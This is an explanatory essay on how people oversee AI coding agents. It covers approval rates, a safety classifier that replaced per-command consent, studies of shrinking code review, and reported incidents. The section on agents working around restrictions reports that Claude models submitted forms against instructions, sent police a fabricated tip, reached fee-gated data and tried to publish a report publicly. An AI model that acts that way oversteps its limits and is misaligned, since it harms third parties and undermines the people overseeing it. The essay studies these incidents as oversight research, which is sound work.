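A log records that someone clicked "approve", but not whether they read the command. By August 2026, Claude Code users were approving 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A rate that high doesn't necessarily mean users were careless. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands.

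A log with no interruptions is just as ambiguous, because the user may have been watching an agent that made no mistakes or may not have been watching. The log also can't record some checks, such as a colleague testing the program the next day.

People don't approve everything at the same rate, which is one clue to how much they check. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented. Judging a plan takes less effort than judging a command, because users already know what they want but have to work out whether a line of code is safe. They may have rejected plans only because they preferred another approach, though, so the 39% doesn't show that they were finding dangers.

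Researchers can measure how well people check an agent's work only if they know the right answer beforehand. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for what the testers believed was an ordinary coding study. Partway through, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated classifier, a separate program that judges each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

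The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers let through, while the testers blocked six that it missed. Requiring permission from both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue may explain the fall, but it can't explain why fresh testers missed five in six. They were working in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than people protecting a real project. The experiment also counted only dangerous commands, so it didn't measure how often the classifier would block a harmless one. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since an agent that pauses less gets more done. Even so, these problems can't easily account for a gap of 75 percentage points.

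### From consent to an automatic check

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making the classifier the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In this "auto mode", the agent acts without asking, and the classifier blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent goes back to asking the user. Auto mode also blocks some actions outright, such as sending secrets to an outside destination. To take one of those actions, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

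After the change, the ordinary user is told what the agent does instead of being asked to approve it, and a classifier, another automated system, overrides the agent when it needs to be stopped. But a quarter of interactive sessions were already starting with permission requests switched off, and for those users auto mode adds a check.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm. Attacks written by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, got past an improved classifier 7% of the time, though they were more malicious than ordinary use. Anthropic recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to live systems.

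### A company that doubled its code

Checking finished work seems to need less attention than approving each step. Programmers have long done this through pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague can review before they join the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output of pull requests within a year.

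The average number of changes per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and by then the company was labelling about 90% of changes as AI-written. The share of changes that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, did not rise.

The total number of changes grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of changes with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The table's last column is approximate because it applies the human-review shares to the growth in total changes.

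| Human review | Per 100 changes before | Out of the 310 that replaced them |
|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |

People therefore reviewed more code than before and commented on more of it, but the amount that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. A reviewer may approve code without comment after reading it carefully and finding nothing wrong, so the middle row could include good reviews as well as empty ones.

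The steady revert rate does not prove that the lost reviews didn't matter, because a change is reverted only if someone notices a fault and decides to undo the change instead of repairing it. With fewer people reading the code, some faults may take longer to find. He and colleagues also looked for repairs. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code than to add a feature there. They call this link between changes and fixes coarse, and say that neither measure captures incidents or code that has become hard to maintain.

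The results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. They are also consistent with two more favourable explanations: the old human reviews caught few serious faults, or the AI reviewers caught those faults instead. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it didn't randomly assign changes to human review, AI review or no review.

Reviewers still checked AI-written code. Compared with other changes by the same author in the same month, AI-written changes were about as likely to get a human review, and they took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the end of the process. Human review declined partly because the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval late in the period.

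These results come from one company with unlimited AI budgets and a public target, so other firms may see smaller gains. The doubling also includes the effect of changes that affected everyone. He and colleagues' main estimate for the effect of AI alone is about a 1.5-fold increase.

### Review in open projects

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations working on AI. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, a share that had barely moved since early 2024. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with traces of AI.

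That gap disappears when the analysis weights the results by contributor, so a minority of people who submit a great many changes may account for it. The rate fell below 30% for a group of contributors the paper calls "fleet operators". But their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before programming agents were in use, so AI can't be the whole reason others review so little of their work.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found even less checking, with most AI-assisted changes in its sample of open-source projects closed without any explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members, although one might expect newcomers to need more. The two studies cover different projects, so neither gives a general rate. In both, someone may also have looked at the code without leaving a record.

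### Agents that work around a restriction

Checking less is safer if the agent stops when it reaches a limit. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which its Claude models didn't stop. The models ran commands on an outside server, submitted real forms and reached data that normally required a fee or a token. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic calls most of this behaviour persistence, meaning that the model finds a way around an obstacle when it can't finish a task as given.

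In one evaluation, a model had instructions to stop before submitting a form. It submitted the form several times, apparently expecting another confirmation page. In another, a model sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. The model's instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but didn't mention submitting forms, so this was more a gap in the instructions than a case of the model evading them. The police system marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it.

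The model sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later. The police department called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic had a record of what the model did, but somebody had to examine that record to find the tip.

Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than security incidents it had reported in July and September. It notified the agencies and briefed the White House. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company has cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can show its safeguards are reliable. The company is also correcting training exercises that had rewarded models for getting around the limits of their tools, and is still searching past records for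 similar cases.

New detection tools blocked every reported case when Anthropic tested them, but this was a modest test because the company already knew what those cases looked like. Cutting off an agent's internet access is a stronger protection because it doesn't depend on recognising the next workaround. However, it suits a laboratory better than an office because it removes abilities that many users want an agent to have.

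### Why an agent's work is harder to check

Li's trend-following algorithm could order the wrong number of shares, but it couldn't switch to trading through someone else's account. An agent can choose among many ways to reach its goal. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public website instead. The classifier blocked the attempt. A file-size limit wouldn't have helped, because the mistake was in the destination.

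A supervisor can also check Li's algorithm against the number of shares its rule should have bought. A new piece of software or a legal memo often has no such figure to check against. Tests can partly check code, but somebody has to choose what to test, and an agent that has misunderstood the request may write tests that confirm its misunderstanding.

The faster an agent works, the harder it is for a person to check everything it produces. Suppose an agent makes four changes an hour and a person needs 30 minutes to check each one properly. Each hour of the agent's work then creates two hours of reading, and five agents create ten. The person can hire help, slow the agents down, or read less. A reviewer who no longer writes code may also take longer to check each change, for the reasons Bainbridge gave about plant operators.

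An AI agent's work is probably easiest to check in programming. Anthropic points out that people can run code to see whether it works, whereas checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take as much expertise as producing it. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's February data, so most of what researchers know about checking agents comes from programming.
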